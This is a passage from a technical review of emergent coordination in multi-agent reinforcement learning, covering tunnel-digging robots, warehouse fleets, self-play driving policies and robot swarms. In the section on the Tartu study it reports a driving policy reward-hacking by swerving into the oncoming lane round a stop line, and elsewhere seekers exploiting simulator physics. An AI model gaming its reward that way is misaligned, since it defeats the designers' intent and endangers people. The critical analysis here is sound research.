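Aina and Ha interpret the unequal workloads as a strategy against congestion, and compare them to the idleness that biologists have observed in ants. Workloads were equal in teams of three but unequal in teams of four and five, and were not measured in larger teams. The idleness could also be a side effect of training. When robots share the pellet rewards, one that does nothing still collects its share, and a newcomer that learns in a busy tunnel with teammates whose policies are frozen may never discover anything useful to do. Removing the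 idle robots would not distinguish between these explanations, since output should hold up in either case. Making them dig would be more informative, because a fall in output would mean that resting was helping the team. Disabling a working robot would also show whether the idle ones are useful as spares.

The study is good evidence that rewards alone do not produce coordination. The robots had a shared reward and still jammed until they had information about one another. Aina and Ha chose that information, including a measure of how crowded the tunnel was, and the order of training, but they did not specify which robots would work or when.

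### Where independent learning breaks down

Yamaguchi studied when independent learners coordinate at all. Simulated agents on a square grid each received a reward of 1 for reaching a single goal and lost 0.005 per step. Yamaguchi varied the grid's width from 8 to 32 cells and the share of cells with an agent from about 3% to 50%. Each of the 19 conditions had 50 training runs with different random seeds. An evaluation round counted as a success only if every agent reached the goal.

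Success was high on small, sparsely filled grids and fell towards zero as the grids became larger or more crowded. Sixteen agents on a grid 16 cells wide quickly converged on coordinated behaviour. Eighteen agents on a grid 24 cells wide repeatedly lost and recovered it, even though they had more room. In successful teams, the agents arrived at about the same time.

Yamaguchi describes three phases (coordinated, fragile and jammed) with a sharp boundary between them, and attributes the fragile phase to drift in $P_i^t$ as other agents learn. Part of the sharp drop in joint success may be simple arithmetic. If each agent independently reaches the goal 95% of the time, all agents succeed 90% of the time in a team of two but only 19% of the time in a team of 32, the smallest and largest teams on the 8-cell grid. The phase boundaries also depend on which conditions Yamaguchi tested, because they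 are based on percentiles of the results.

The agents were less independent than the term suggests, since they shared one network and learned from one pool of experience. They could behave differently in the same position only because each agent's input included an identifying label. Without the labels, learning was steady but the coordinated phase disappeared. Yamaguchi takes this as proof that small differences between agents cause the drift. But a shared policy that keeps changing should still alter what each agent faces, so it seems as likely that the agents needed some way to take different roles. In either case, an engineer who monitors only the stability of training could miss that the team never learned to work together.

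The map gives designers reason to be cautious about test results. If two robots coordinate without being told to, that is poor evidence of how a team of thirty will behave, and a larger building may cause trouble even if it is less crowded.

### Leaders nobody appointed

In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a team with a common task develops leaders. Three simulated agents had to push a box past obstacles to a target. The reward depended on the box's progress, pushing, arrival and collisions, and assigned no roles. During training, a network with access to the whole scene evaluated each agent's actions, but afterwards each agent acted on its own observations. Engineers often use this arrangement to reduce non-stationarity, because the evaluating network has information about every agent's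 actions.

To find leaders, Chen and colleagues measured how much each agent's action would change if another agent's state changed slightly. Write $|\nabla_{ji}|$ for the sensitivity of agent $j$'s action to agent $i$'s state. Agent $i$'s influence is then

$$D_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big( |\nabla_{ji}| - |\nabla_{ij}| \big),$$

the amount by which others respond to it more than it responds to them. (This $D_i$ has nothing to do with the difference reward.) With the target at the top left, agent 1 had the most influence for the first 12 steps, while the team pushed the box straight up. Agent 2 had the most while they manoeuvred it between two obstacles, and agent 1 again on the final stretch. When the target moved to the top right, agent 3 took over the middle phase instead.

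Chen and colleagues count a hierarchy whenever one agent's influence exceeds another's. Exact ties practically never occur, so with this measure they will almost always find a hierarchy. A strong response to a teammate also doesn't show that the teammate is leading, because the agent may be responding to avoid a collision.

Chen and colleagues' results on randomness are more useful. They retrained the team with six random seeds for each layout, keeping the reward the same. In some runs agent 1 led throughout, while in others the leader changed. A designer who wants a particular robot to lead, perhaps because it has the best camera, cannot rely on the reward to produce that outcome. Chen and colleagues also say that the shifting hierarchy makes the team more efficient and robust, but influence curves alone cannot show this. Testing the claim would require comparing how well teams with fixed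 and changing leaders pushed the box.

### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

A situation is fully cooperative when all the robots receive the same reward, such as the total output of a team digging a tunnel, and fully competitive when one robot's gain is always another's loss. Most situations are mixed. Digging robots that split the output all benefit when traffic flows through the tunnel, but each also benefits from having a place in it. Racing drones gain by beating each other, but both lose if they crash.

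The mix of cooperation and competition in the robots' rewards affects which emergent behaviour a designer should expect. Suppose two diggers are each rewarded for the loads they carry per minute minus the loads the other carries. If one carries 1.0 and the other 1.2, the slower robot's reward is −0.2. If the slower robot parks in the entrance, neither can carry anything and its reward rises to 0. Blocking is therefore the better choice for that robot, even though it stops all the team's work. In a race, however, the designer may want robots to learn blocking.

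Agents can also coordinate their movement without sharing a goal. Chen and colleagues cite work by Hahn and colleagues, who trained simulated prey to escape a predator, each in its own interest, and found that they formed flocks. An observer could easily mistake this for teamwork. Designers who plan to rely on such a pattern should check what sustains it, since prey that flock for their own safety have no reason to stay together once the predator is gone.

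### Opponents as a curriculum

Competition helps training because opponents pose increasingly difficult problems. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, in which teams of simulated hiders and seekers played in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The reward depended on whether the seekers could see a hider, and nothing rewarded building or climbing. Hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, seekers learned to climb over with ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. Each discovery defeated the other team's strategy, so that team had to learn a new one.

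An evenly matched opponent also makes a win-or-lose reward more informative. If a policy wins with probability $p$, the variance of its result is $p(1-p)$. Against a champion it beats 1% of the time, the variance is about 0.01. Nearly every attempt ends in a loss, so the results do little to distinguish good actions from bad ones. The policy wins about half the time against a copy of itself, which raises the variance to 0.25, the maximum. Self-play keeps the win rate near one half as the policy improves.

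Cooperation doesn't automatically create a training curriculum, because a better teammate makes the task easier and may leave a robot with less incentive to learn. This is partly why Aina and Ha had to build their curriculum by hand, adding one robot at a time.

However, designers don't control the curriculum that opponents create. An agent playing against itself wins about 50% of the time whether both sides are improving or they are cycling through tactics that each beat the last but lose to an older one, so designers need fixed opponents to measure progress. Opponents may also push each other to exploit flaws in the simulator. OpenAI's seekers eventually learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which worked only because of how the simulation handled movement.

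### Amazon's warehouses

If one company owns all the robots and the floor they run on, a central computer can tell each robot what to do, and no division of labour needs to emerge. Amazon has deployed more than a million robots in over 300 facilities. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, describes a central coordinator that assigns the robots tasks, such as fetching a shelf and carrying it to a workstation.

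Even a central controller has to choose among about $10^{699}$ joint actions for a thousand robots with five actions each. Amazon's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* describes a path planner that worked out each robot's route separately, because optimising all the routes together would have taken too long. The routes then interfere with each other, and *DeepFleet* lists congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves as emergent phenomena that delay the robots. In these warehouses the designers prescribe the work, and the emergent behaviour is mostly a nuisance they want to predict.

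Amazon's earlier approach used a network that forecasts delays at each point on the floor over the next 60 seconds, so each robot's planner can route around them. Amazon found that this raised sorting-centre throughput by 4.4% in simulations based on real trajectories.

DeepFleet is a set of four larger models that learn to forecast the movements of whole fleets from records of past ones. Amazon explains that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, even though its engineers know exactly which algorithms the robots run. So even in a centrally coordinated system, knowing all the rules isn't enough to predict the traffic in time to act on it.

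The engineers tested the models on a week of data from seven floors that they had kept out of training. One measure was the share of travel time that robots lose to each other, which is 20% if a trip takes 50 seconds and would have taken 40 on an empty floor. The best model predicts each robot's next action from data on that robot and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. When run for every robot at once, it reproduced the congestion share with a relative error of 3.4%, or less than one percentage point on a share of 20%. A model nine times larger that treated the whole floor as an image had an error of 187%. Local interactions evidently provide most of the information needed to predict congestion across the floor, at least a minute ahead.

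Amazon's claims about the benefits are harder to assess. In its June 2025 announcement, Amazon promised that DeepFleet would improve the fleet's travel time by 10%, but gave no method or data. Amazon's researchers later wrote that the models can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, raising efficiency by 10%, but their post ends by calling task assignment a longer-term goal. The technical paper tests only the models' forecasts and says Amazon hopes "eventually" to use them for more than simulation.

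Even if the 10% figure were well documented, it would only compare one centrally coordinated fleet with another, so it could not show whether robots should coordinate themselves. The stronger argument for central coordination in a warehouse is that the owner controls the layout and every robot, the radio link is reliable, and the tasks are known. A designer therefore gains little from letting the robots work out their own division of labour. In a collapsed mine with no radio contact, or on a street with other companies' robots, there may be no central coordinator.

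### When people are the other agents

People who work near robots also choose actions, see only part of the scene and learn from experience, so they change the problem the robots have to solve just as another robot would. But designers cannot reset people or train them in simulation.

Robots usually stop learning when they are deployed, while the people around them keep adapting. A warehouse robot might meet someone in an aisle 40 times an hour, and whoever gives way waits five seconds. In training, the simulated people gave way half the time, so the robot lost 100 seconds an hour. The staff soon notice that it always stops for them, so they stop giving way. The robot now loses 200 seconds an hour with the same policy, because the staff no longer behave like the simulated people it trained with. Adaptation can also be dangerous. A driver whose semi-automated car has kept its lane for months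 may pay less attention to the road and react late when the car fails to.

A convention that robots learned among themselves is most likely to fail with people when it depends on something people lack. Suppose a maintenance worker walks into Aina and Ha's tunnel. The robots judge how busy the tunnel is from virtual marks that only robots leave, so they would not count the worker, and the worker could not read the marks to see which robots are coming. Similarly, in the box-pushing layouts with two obstacles, each agent receives 20 numbers that describe only itself, its two teammates, the obstacles, the box and the target, so it has no input that could represent a person.

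Other conventions fail because they are arbitrary. In the tunnel study, robots trained with methods that learned from joint actions tended to work two at a time while the rest waited, whereas independent learners more often formed two lanes, one in each direction. Either convention can work if every robot follows it. But a person who joins cannot know which one the team uses, and retraining might produce the other. People are more likely to follow a convention successfully if they can see it in the robots' movements, if it resembles one they already use, and if a mistake causes only a short delay.

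Engineers can check some of this before anyone meets the robots by running a policy with partners from separate training runs. If it fails with robots that learned a different convention, it will probably fail with people too. Success is weaker evidence that it will work with people, because robots trained in the same simulator have the same gaps in their training. The tests with people then need to last for weeks, because someone who is cautious around a new robot at first may walk straight in front of it a few days later.

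## Which traffic rules emerge from self-play, and which must be written in?

Some traffic rules, such as keeping a safe distance, protect any driver who follows them, while others, such as keeping to the right, work only if everyone else follows them too. Training many copies of one policy together in simulated traffic shows which rules a car learns just from being rewarded for arriving without a crash, and which it never learns.

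### A billion kilometres without a human driver

The largest experiment of this kind used Gigaflow, a simulator and training method from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The simulator ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users heading for random destinations on synthetic maps. The researchers used no recordings of human drivers.

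One network with six million parameters controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each agent received the positions and speeds of nearby agents, but not their destinations. The researchers occasionally blinded up to 5% of agents to other vehicles and had up to 10% brake sharply at random, to keep the policy from relying on everyone else's good behaviour.

The agents learned to take turns when two lanes merged, to untangle gridlock and to make multi-point turns when an accident blocked the road. The reward had no terms for these behaviours. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a motorway. After about 3 million km of practice, cars in the farthest lane still sometimes failed to merge, but after 90 million km they all got through reliably.

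### Nine reward terms

The reward has nine terms, although the researchers call it minimalistic. Two terms reward agents for reaching waypoints and moving forward, and six penalise collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and taking time. The ninth rewards driving along the middle of a lane in the direction marked on the map.

So the designers wrote in several traffic rules, including which side of the road to use. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports "emergent left-hand-traffic driving without explicit supervision" from a similar system. But its simulator penalises driving against the direction of a lane, and the map of a left-hand-traffic city already specifies lane directions. A policy that follows lanes will therefore drive on the left there. It gets the convention from the map, although being able to follow it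 in an unfamiliar city is a useful skill.

A penalty alone was not enough to make cars wait at red lights, because discounting makes a reward worth less the longer it is delayed. If, for example, the discount factor is 0.99 per 0.3-second step, a destination beyond the lights that is worth 1 now is worth 0.72 after a 10-second wait and 0.13 after a minute. Running the light would gain a car 0.28 in the first case and 0.87 in the second, so a penalty of 0.5 would deter it only at the shorter light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept every red light in training to ten seconds or less. In later tests, the trained policy also waited at much longer lights, which they attribute to its reacting only to the current scene.

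### One policy, many driving styles

The designers didn't fix the weights of the reward terms. They drew new weights for each agent in each episode and gave them to the policy as inputs, a technique called reward conditioning:

$$r = \sum_k \alpha_k r_k, \qquad a \sim \pi(a \mid o, \alpha).$$

Here $r_k$ is the $k$-th reward term, $\alpha_k$ is its weight, $o$ is what the agent observes and $a$ is its action. The network learns to drive under many different weightings. An engineer can later lower the weight on red lights to make the car more likely to run them, without retraining.

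Reward conditioning also makes the training traffic more varied. Some agents drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. No agent can observe another's reward weights, so each has to cope with all of these styles.

This gives people some control over a policy after training, but they can adjust only the terms that somebody wrote into the reward. Gigaflow's reward has no term for giving way to traffic on a main road, so no setting adjusts how closely a car follows that rule.

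### What 3 million kilometres measure

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three driving benchmarks without training it on any of them, and it beat the previous best result on each. CARLA uses long routes with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes from recorded traffic. In Waymax, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged only five of these collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because a benchmark-controlled car drove into the policy's car, or because the scene began with a collision already under way.

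In a different test, a car travelled more than 3 million km on average between incidents. For reference, the researchers note that human drivers in the United States travel about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The two figures aren't comparable, because for the long test they reduced the random disturbances, let the policy make decisions more often, and set every agent's weights to prioritise safety.

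More importantly, the same policy controlled all the traffic. If every car had learned that main-road traffic gives way to side roads, the cars could have driven just as far without an incident. The test is good evidence that the agents' habits are compatible with each other, but it can't show whether they would be compatible with those of human drivers.

We can't settle this from benchmark scores either, because benchmarks differ in which rules they count. In CARLA, running a red light lowers the score nearly as much as hitting another vehicle, but nuPlan's score doesn't include red-light violations.

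### Encounters in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), a team in Estonia, tested individual rules more directly. They tried to build on Gigaflow, hoping eventually to drive a real car in the city of Tartu. They trained their policies on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes, using a reward modelled on Gigaflow's. Then they staged encounters in simulation and recorded what one of the policies did.

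| Rule | What the designers wrote | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Turn from the correct lane | Rewards for following lanes | Turned from the wrong lane in 1 of 128 tests |
| Avoid other cars at junctions | A penalty for collisions | Had no collisions in 63 tests |
| Give way when joining a main road | Nothing | The main-road car gave way in 59% of the same 63 tests |
| Stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing | Nothing | Stopped in 39% of 64 tests |
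| Stop at red lights | A penalty for touching the stop line | Sometimes drove round the line |

The near-perfect result for turning lanes is probably due in part to the map. No reward term covers turning lanes, but the map connects lanes only where a car may legally drive between them. A car that turns from the wrong lane therefore has no lane to follow through the junction and may cut across another car. The policy's timing was less like a human driver's. It usually moved over early for right turns, but for left turns it changed lanes only one to three seconds before turning.

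In the junction tests, one car approached on a main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. They would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. The main-road car gave way in about 37 of the 63 tests, which suggests that legal priority made no difference. The result doesn't show that the policy prefers to let side-road cars go first, because a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

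Sisask and colleagues then hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the tests. Yielding changed in only one test, so something else must have determined which car went first, perhaps which one would reach the junction a moment earlier.

They also tested the car with pedestrians who were already crossing. It stopped for them in 14% of cases, drove behind them in 71% and drove in front of them in 15%. The researchers count the first two outcomes as yielding, which is generous because driving behind a pedestrian may just be the quickest way to avoid hitting them. Pedestrians in training followed fixed paths whatever the cars did, so the policy could not learn that a real person might hesitate or step back. *SHRED* (2026) describes training pedestrians and cyclists together with the cars, each with their own rewards. That could make the encounters more realistic, but wouldn't by itself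 determine who should go first.

The researchers inspected 110 of the red-light violations on the CARLA benchmark. In about 84% of them, the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training reward did not. In the other 16%, a clear case of reward hacking, the car avoided the penalty by driving round the stop line in the oncoming lane, since the line covered only the lane entering the junction.

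The team also watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, the policy had no other car to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous. The policy mostly achieved the sign's purpose without a reward for obeying it.

### Why the reward does not determine who goes first

Suppose two cars reach a junction together. The car that goes first receives a reward of 1, and the one that waits receives 0.9. If both wait, they delay each other and receive 0.5 each, and if both go, they crash and lose 10 each. The table gives the main-road car's reward first.

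| | Side-road car goes | Side-road car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road car goes | −10, −10 | 1, 0.9 |
| Main-road car waits | 0.9, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Either the main-road car or the side-road car can go first, and both arrangements are stable because neither car can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The rewards add up to 1.9 either way. Raising the crash penalty from 10 to 1,000 makes a crash less attractive but gives the cars no reason to choose one arrangement over the other.

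Avoiding collisions therefore follows from the objective. Legal priority is only one of several conventions that would work, and a policy trained on these rewards has no access to the traffic code that specifies it.

Priority rules aren't always arbitrary. Main-road traffic is often faster, so stopping it wastes more time and energy. If waiting reduced the main-road car's reward to 0.7, the illegal arrangement would be worse overall, with a total of 1.7. But it would still be stable, because each car maximises its own reward and the main-road car would get more reward from waiting than from crashing. The 63 Tartu tests show no sign that efficiency led the policy to the legal convention.

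As with the tunnel robots' traffic patterns, the danger comes when a person joins in. For example, a driver on the main road may expect a side-road car to wait when the policy driving it is about to pull out. The policy may detect in time that the other car is not slowing down, but this leaves less room for error than if both had followed the same rule. Sisask and colleagues list overreliance on other vehicles' cooperation among their policies' likely weaknesses.

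### Could a larger model have learned the rule?

The Tartu policy drove much worse than Gigaflow's, with a driving score of 29 on CARLA's standard test routes compared with 93. Its network was about a tenth the size, it had 57 years of simulated experience instead of 9,500, and it trained on a different map. The study can't show which of these differences mattered most, or whether Gigaflow's policy would do as badly in the staged encounters.

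The designers also deliberately left out a penalty at stop lines, because their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs and they did not want cars to stop at an empty give-way line. So the tests show what happens when the reward omits a rule, not whether a policy can learn a rule that its reward includes.

Gigaflow almost never broke stop-sign rules on CARLA. The main text of its paper lists running stop signs among the things the reward penalises, but the appendix that defines the reward mentions only red lights. The low violation rate suggests that the reward did include a stop-sign penalty, because a car otherwise gains nothing by stopping at an empty junction. If so, the stop-sign rule was also written in.

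A bigger network and more training would probably reduce the Tartu policy's collisions and wrong turns. The policy might also learn to use the stop line to decide which car goes first, because both cars can see it. But the line would work equally well as a signal to go or to wait, so a more capable policy could end up following the wrong rule more consistently.

### Writing the rule into the reward

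The most direct remedy is to penalise a side-road car for going first, but a small penalty may not be enough. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 makes the illegal arrangement worse than the legal one. But if the main-road car has already learned to wait, the side-road car receives 0.8 if it goes and 0.5 if it also waits. The penalty has to exceed 0.5 to give the side-road car a reason to change.

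Wu and colleagues built this approach into their simulator, which checks the main driving rules directly, reduces the reward for each violation, and can stop or remove the offending vehicle. Such penalties are easier to compare with the traffic code than behaviour a network has learned from data.

But somebody has to define each violation so that a computer can detect it. For red lights, Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, so that using the oncoming lane no longer helps. They have not found a general way to detect whether a car gave way at a stop line, which is hard partly because it depends on what the other driver would otherwise have done. A main-road car that slows down might be making room for the side-road car, or it might be about to turn. A simulator could replay the encounter without the side-road car and compare,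 much as a difference reward does for a team, but doing this at every junction would take a lot of computing.

Changing the weight of a written penalty may also have less effect than engineers expect. In the Tartu study, raising the weight on leaving the road made cars leave it less often only up to a value of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. The collision weight clearly mattered, however, since pairs of cars that both had very low collision weights made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions.

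### Half an hour of human driving

Recordings of people can supply conventions that designers find hard to define. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how much recorded driving this takes. Their reward was simpler than Gigaflow's: 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

First they trained a small network, called the anchor, to copy people driving Waymo's cars. Then they trained the driving policy by self-play and penalised it for departing from the anchor. Training minimised

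$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathbb E_o\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, $\tau$ is the anchor and $\pi$ is the policy. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.075.

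Suppose the anchor waits at a junction 95% of the time. A policy that also waits 95% of the time has a divergence of 0, while one that waits 5% of the time has a divergence of 2.65. When two conventions earn the same reward, even a small weight on divergence can determine which one the policy adopts.

The researchers tested the policies in simulation among recorded human drivers, who followed their original paths whatever the policy did. The table also includes a model trained mainly by imitation on a much larger set of recordings.

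| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The remaining collisions were also less severe. For the anchored policy the researchers examined, the share with a change in speed above 15 mph fell from 23% to 2%. With the same 30 minutes of data, the self-play policy completed 97% of the scenes without a collision or leaving the road, compared with 37% for its anchor alone, so it was not just copying the anchor.

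However, self-play without any human data also completed 97%. The anchored policy had fewer collisions but left the road more often, so the human data affected the type of failure more than the failure rate. This change is still useful, because hitting another road user is usually worse than clipping a kerb.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from learning who should go first. The anchored policy drove much more slowly, averaging 64 steps to finish a scene instead of 38, and slower cars have more time to avoid a crash. Cornelisse and colleagues report that the policy gave way at junctions and kept a greater distance from other cars, but they judged this from videos. Running the Tartu junction tests on the anchored policy would show whether it had learned legal priority. The two policies' networks are about the same size, so the comparison would be fairly informative.

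### Anchoring to a larger model

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, had earlier used a much larger anchor. Their method, SPACeR, starts with a reference model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of human driving. During self-play, the policy receives an additional reward at every step for acting as the reference model would:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s),$$

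where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. An action with a probability of 0.5 adds −0.7 before weighting, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds −4.6. SPACeR also uses a KL penalty like the one above, with the two distributions swapped.

Like the network that evaluated the box-pushing agents, the reference model receives information about the whole scene and is used only in training. It evaluates each car's action separately at every step, which makes it easier to identify which actions led to good or bad outcomes. The finished policy has only about 65,000 parameters and simulates traffic roughly ten times as fast as the large imitation models.

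SPACeR scored 0.741 on a measure of resemblance to human driving, compared with 0.710 for self-play alone and 0.766 for the reference model. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that pedestrians and cyclists in SPACeR's main training runs followed recorded human paths, which makes it harder to isolate the anchor's effect. But the self-play baseline presumably trained with the same recorded paths, so its lower score still suggests that the anchor helped.

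A policy can drive like a human and still be unsafe or break the law. In the comparison by Cornelisse and colleagues, the imitation model had the highest realism score but more at-fault collisions than the self-play policies anchored to as little as ten minutes of human driving data. If drivers in a city rarely stop for waiting pedestrians, a policy anchored to their driving will also learn to drive past them.

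Human data therefore seems better for customs that are hard to define, such as how long a gap to leave before pulling out. Explicit penalties are better for rules that a computer can check or that designers want cars to follow more strictly than people do. Sisask and colleagues propose using both methods for Tartu.

### Does good driving need self-play?

Xiaomi's driving team trained a strong policy mostly without self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy trained among recorded vehicles and vehicles controlled by a simple car-following formula. The policy scored 94.25 on nuPlan's main set of scenes with responsive traffic, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.80. Letting it control some of the surrounding cars as well brought only a small benefit on nuPlan.

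The team attributes this to the benchmark, because nuPlan uses the same kind of formula to control the surrounding cars. The formula keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead but doesn't negotiate the way a person would, so practice at negotiating earns few extra points. The explanation is plausible, and Xiaomi uses self-play for the version it deploys on real roads. But the explanation also means nuPlan can't show whether self-play helps a car deal with people.

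A learner can also pick up conventions from the vehicles around it. A recorded driver with priority doesn't slow down for the learner, so a learner that pulls out in front is likely to be hit. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies only among recorded drivers, and their at-fault collision rate in that traffic was 0.2–0.3%. But among copies of themselves, they collided in 0.8–1.2% of cases, compared with 0.2% for self-play policies anchored to 30 minutes of human driving. A car can learn to respect other drivers' priority from recordings, but it gets no practice with drivers who respond to what it does.

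## Can a swarm's group behaviour be chosen in advance?

A robot swarm is a group of simple robots that each act on what they sense nearby, with no central controller. Swarm builders want the group to gather, spread out or form a ring, although no individual robot's program specifies these group behaviours. For them, emergent behaviour is a design goal, and the difficulty is producing the particular behaviour they want.

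The Designing Emergence Laboratory at Harvard asks whether one can predict the collective outcome from the agents' rules, and whether one can design rules that guarantee a particular outcome. These are often called the forward and inverse problems. Let $\theta$ be the robots' rules and settings, and $F(\theta)$ the group's resulting behaviour. One can find $F(\theta)$ for a given $\theta$ by running the robots or a simulation, as Steels did with his rock collectors. The inverse problem is to find a $\theta$ that produces a behaviour chosen beforehand. There may be no such $\theta$, or thousands, and a small change in $\theta$ may change the outcome completely.

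Training a team with a shared reward is one way to tackle the inverse problem of finding individual rules that produce a chosen group behaviour, because the algorithm searches for those rules. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, considered optimisation the only truly general approach. The alternatives work only under specific assumptions, but some offer stronger guarantees.

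### Patterns with a proof

In the Delft thesis *Automatic Design of Verifiable Robot Swarms*, Coppola (2021) breaks a collective goal into objectives that each robot can check for itself. Suppose four robots on a grid should form a row running east to west, and each can sense only the eight cells around it. In the finished row, each robot senses a neighbour only to its east, only to its west, or on both sides. The designer lists these three views as desired. A robot with a desired view stays put, and any other robot keeps moving.

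Two separate pairs would also give every robot a desired view, so the designer must forbid moves that break up the group. A single row is then the only arrangement in which every robot can stop. The robots might fail to reach it because of a deadlock, in which some robots have the wrong view but none can make an allowed move, or a livelock, in which they shuffle through the same arrangements forever. Coppola's method checks the rules for both problems, and for safety.

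Such a proof covers every possible run of the model, not just the runs somebody has simulated. Coppola also optimises the robots' choices by making desired views more likely, and the computation needed to evaluate a set of choices depends on the number of possible views. In the grid example there are $2^8 = 256$ views, whether the group has ten robots or a thousand.

The weak point is that real robots may not match the model. Coppola tested pattern formation on an idealised system and then on simulated particles and small drones. In separate work on real drones, Coppola helped develop a radio-based sensor that lets tiny drones locate each other in any direction and in any light, but it cannot determine their relative positions when they fly parallel to each other. A proof that assumes each drone knows where its neighbours are would not cover that case.

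The designer also has to find suitable local views, which is harder for foraging than for forming a row. Coppola's last framework therefore learns from data how local sensor readings relate to group performance, and how one reading leads to the next. This saves the designer some work, but any conclusion is only as reliable as the learned models.

### A map of where robots circle

In *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2026) take a rule that sometimes works and ask under what conditions it works reliably. They borrow the phase diagram from chemistry, where it shows whether water is ice, liquid or vapour at each temperature and pressure.

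Their robots follow the same rule as the circling one-bit vehicles that Vega and Nowzari imagined. Each robot turns one way when another robot is in view and the other way when none is. This rule can produce milling, in which the group forms a rotating ring. The researchers varied the number of robots $N$, their speed, their turning rate, how far they can see, and the angle $\phi$ of their field of view.

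They also had to define milling so that a computer could recognise it. The robots must keep moving at their set speed, and their distances from the group's centre must be nearly equal:

$$\frac{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}{d_{\min}} < 0.01.$$

If the nearest robot is 50 cm from the centre, the farthest can be at most 50.5 cm from it. The researchers chose this limit by eye, so that anyone watching would agree the robots were milling.

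They simulated each combination of settings ten times and coloured the diagram by how often milling occurred. With the other settings fixed, a plot of $N$ against $\phi$ showed milling only in a narrow band. Outside that band, the same rule produced lopsided ovals, clumps of colliding robots, or several separate groups.

Once the map exists, a designer can work backwards from the behaviour they want by picking a point inside the band. If a robot breaks down just before a mission, the operator can also use the map to check whether the remaining robots should still form a ring. An optimiser that returned only the best design would not provide that information.

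Vega and colleagues describe the mapped regions as sufficient conditions for the behaviour, which is too strong a claim for a map based on samples. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, though success at neighbouring points makes such a high rate less likely. The map is also based on open ground and robots that start close enough together to form one connected group. Covering the full parameter range with ten values for each of five parameters, and ten runs per combination, would take a million simulations.

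### Six robots and seven

The researchers then tested the map on TurboPis, wheeled robots 19 cm long. Each carried a green ball on top and a camera that reported only whether anything green was in view. The cameras had a range of about 1.1 m and a 50° field of view. Six robots milled, as the map predicted, when they moved at 0.25 m/s and turned at 45° per second. The map also predicted milling for seven robots, but their ring gradually broke apart.

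The ring's geometry may explain this. Each robot's camera sees 25° to either side of its direction of travel. In a ring of $N$ evenly spaced robots, the next robot is $180°/N$ to one side. With six robots that angle is 30°, well out of view, but with seven it is 25.7°, less than a degree out of view. A slight wobble, which the simulated robots did not have, could then bring the next robot into view and make the one behind turn the wrong way.

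Under a second rule, robots reverse when they see another robot and otherwise turn on the spot, which spreads them out evenly. In simulation this worked at every speed and turning rate tested, and eight TurboPis spread out in every physical trial. The researchers also report a high success rate at other points that the maps marked as reliable, but give no figure. A designer who can choose between behaviours should probably prefer one that covers a wide region of the map, and pick a point well inside that region.

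### Building and digging with two numbers

*Robotectonics* (Giardina, Prasath and Mahadevan, 2026) describes robots built at Harvard that follow a few hand-written rules and do not learn. One number determines whether they pile up material or tunnel through it, and a second determines how closely they cooperate.

They drive around an arena of 67 by 56 cm with 200 small cylinders along its edge. An overhead camera tracks them, and a projector lights up the floor wherever they have recently been. The light works like the virtual pheromones in Aina and Ha's tunnel, and loses half its brightness in about 35 seconds. Each robot has a light sensor on either side and a magnet for carrying cylinders. It turns at a rate

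$$\Omega = \frac{1}{l_s}\left[C \tanh\!\left(\alpha d K\,\frac{c_L - c_R}{c_{\max}}\right) + (1-C)\,b \sin(\pi W)\right].$$

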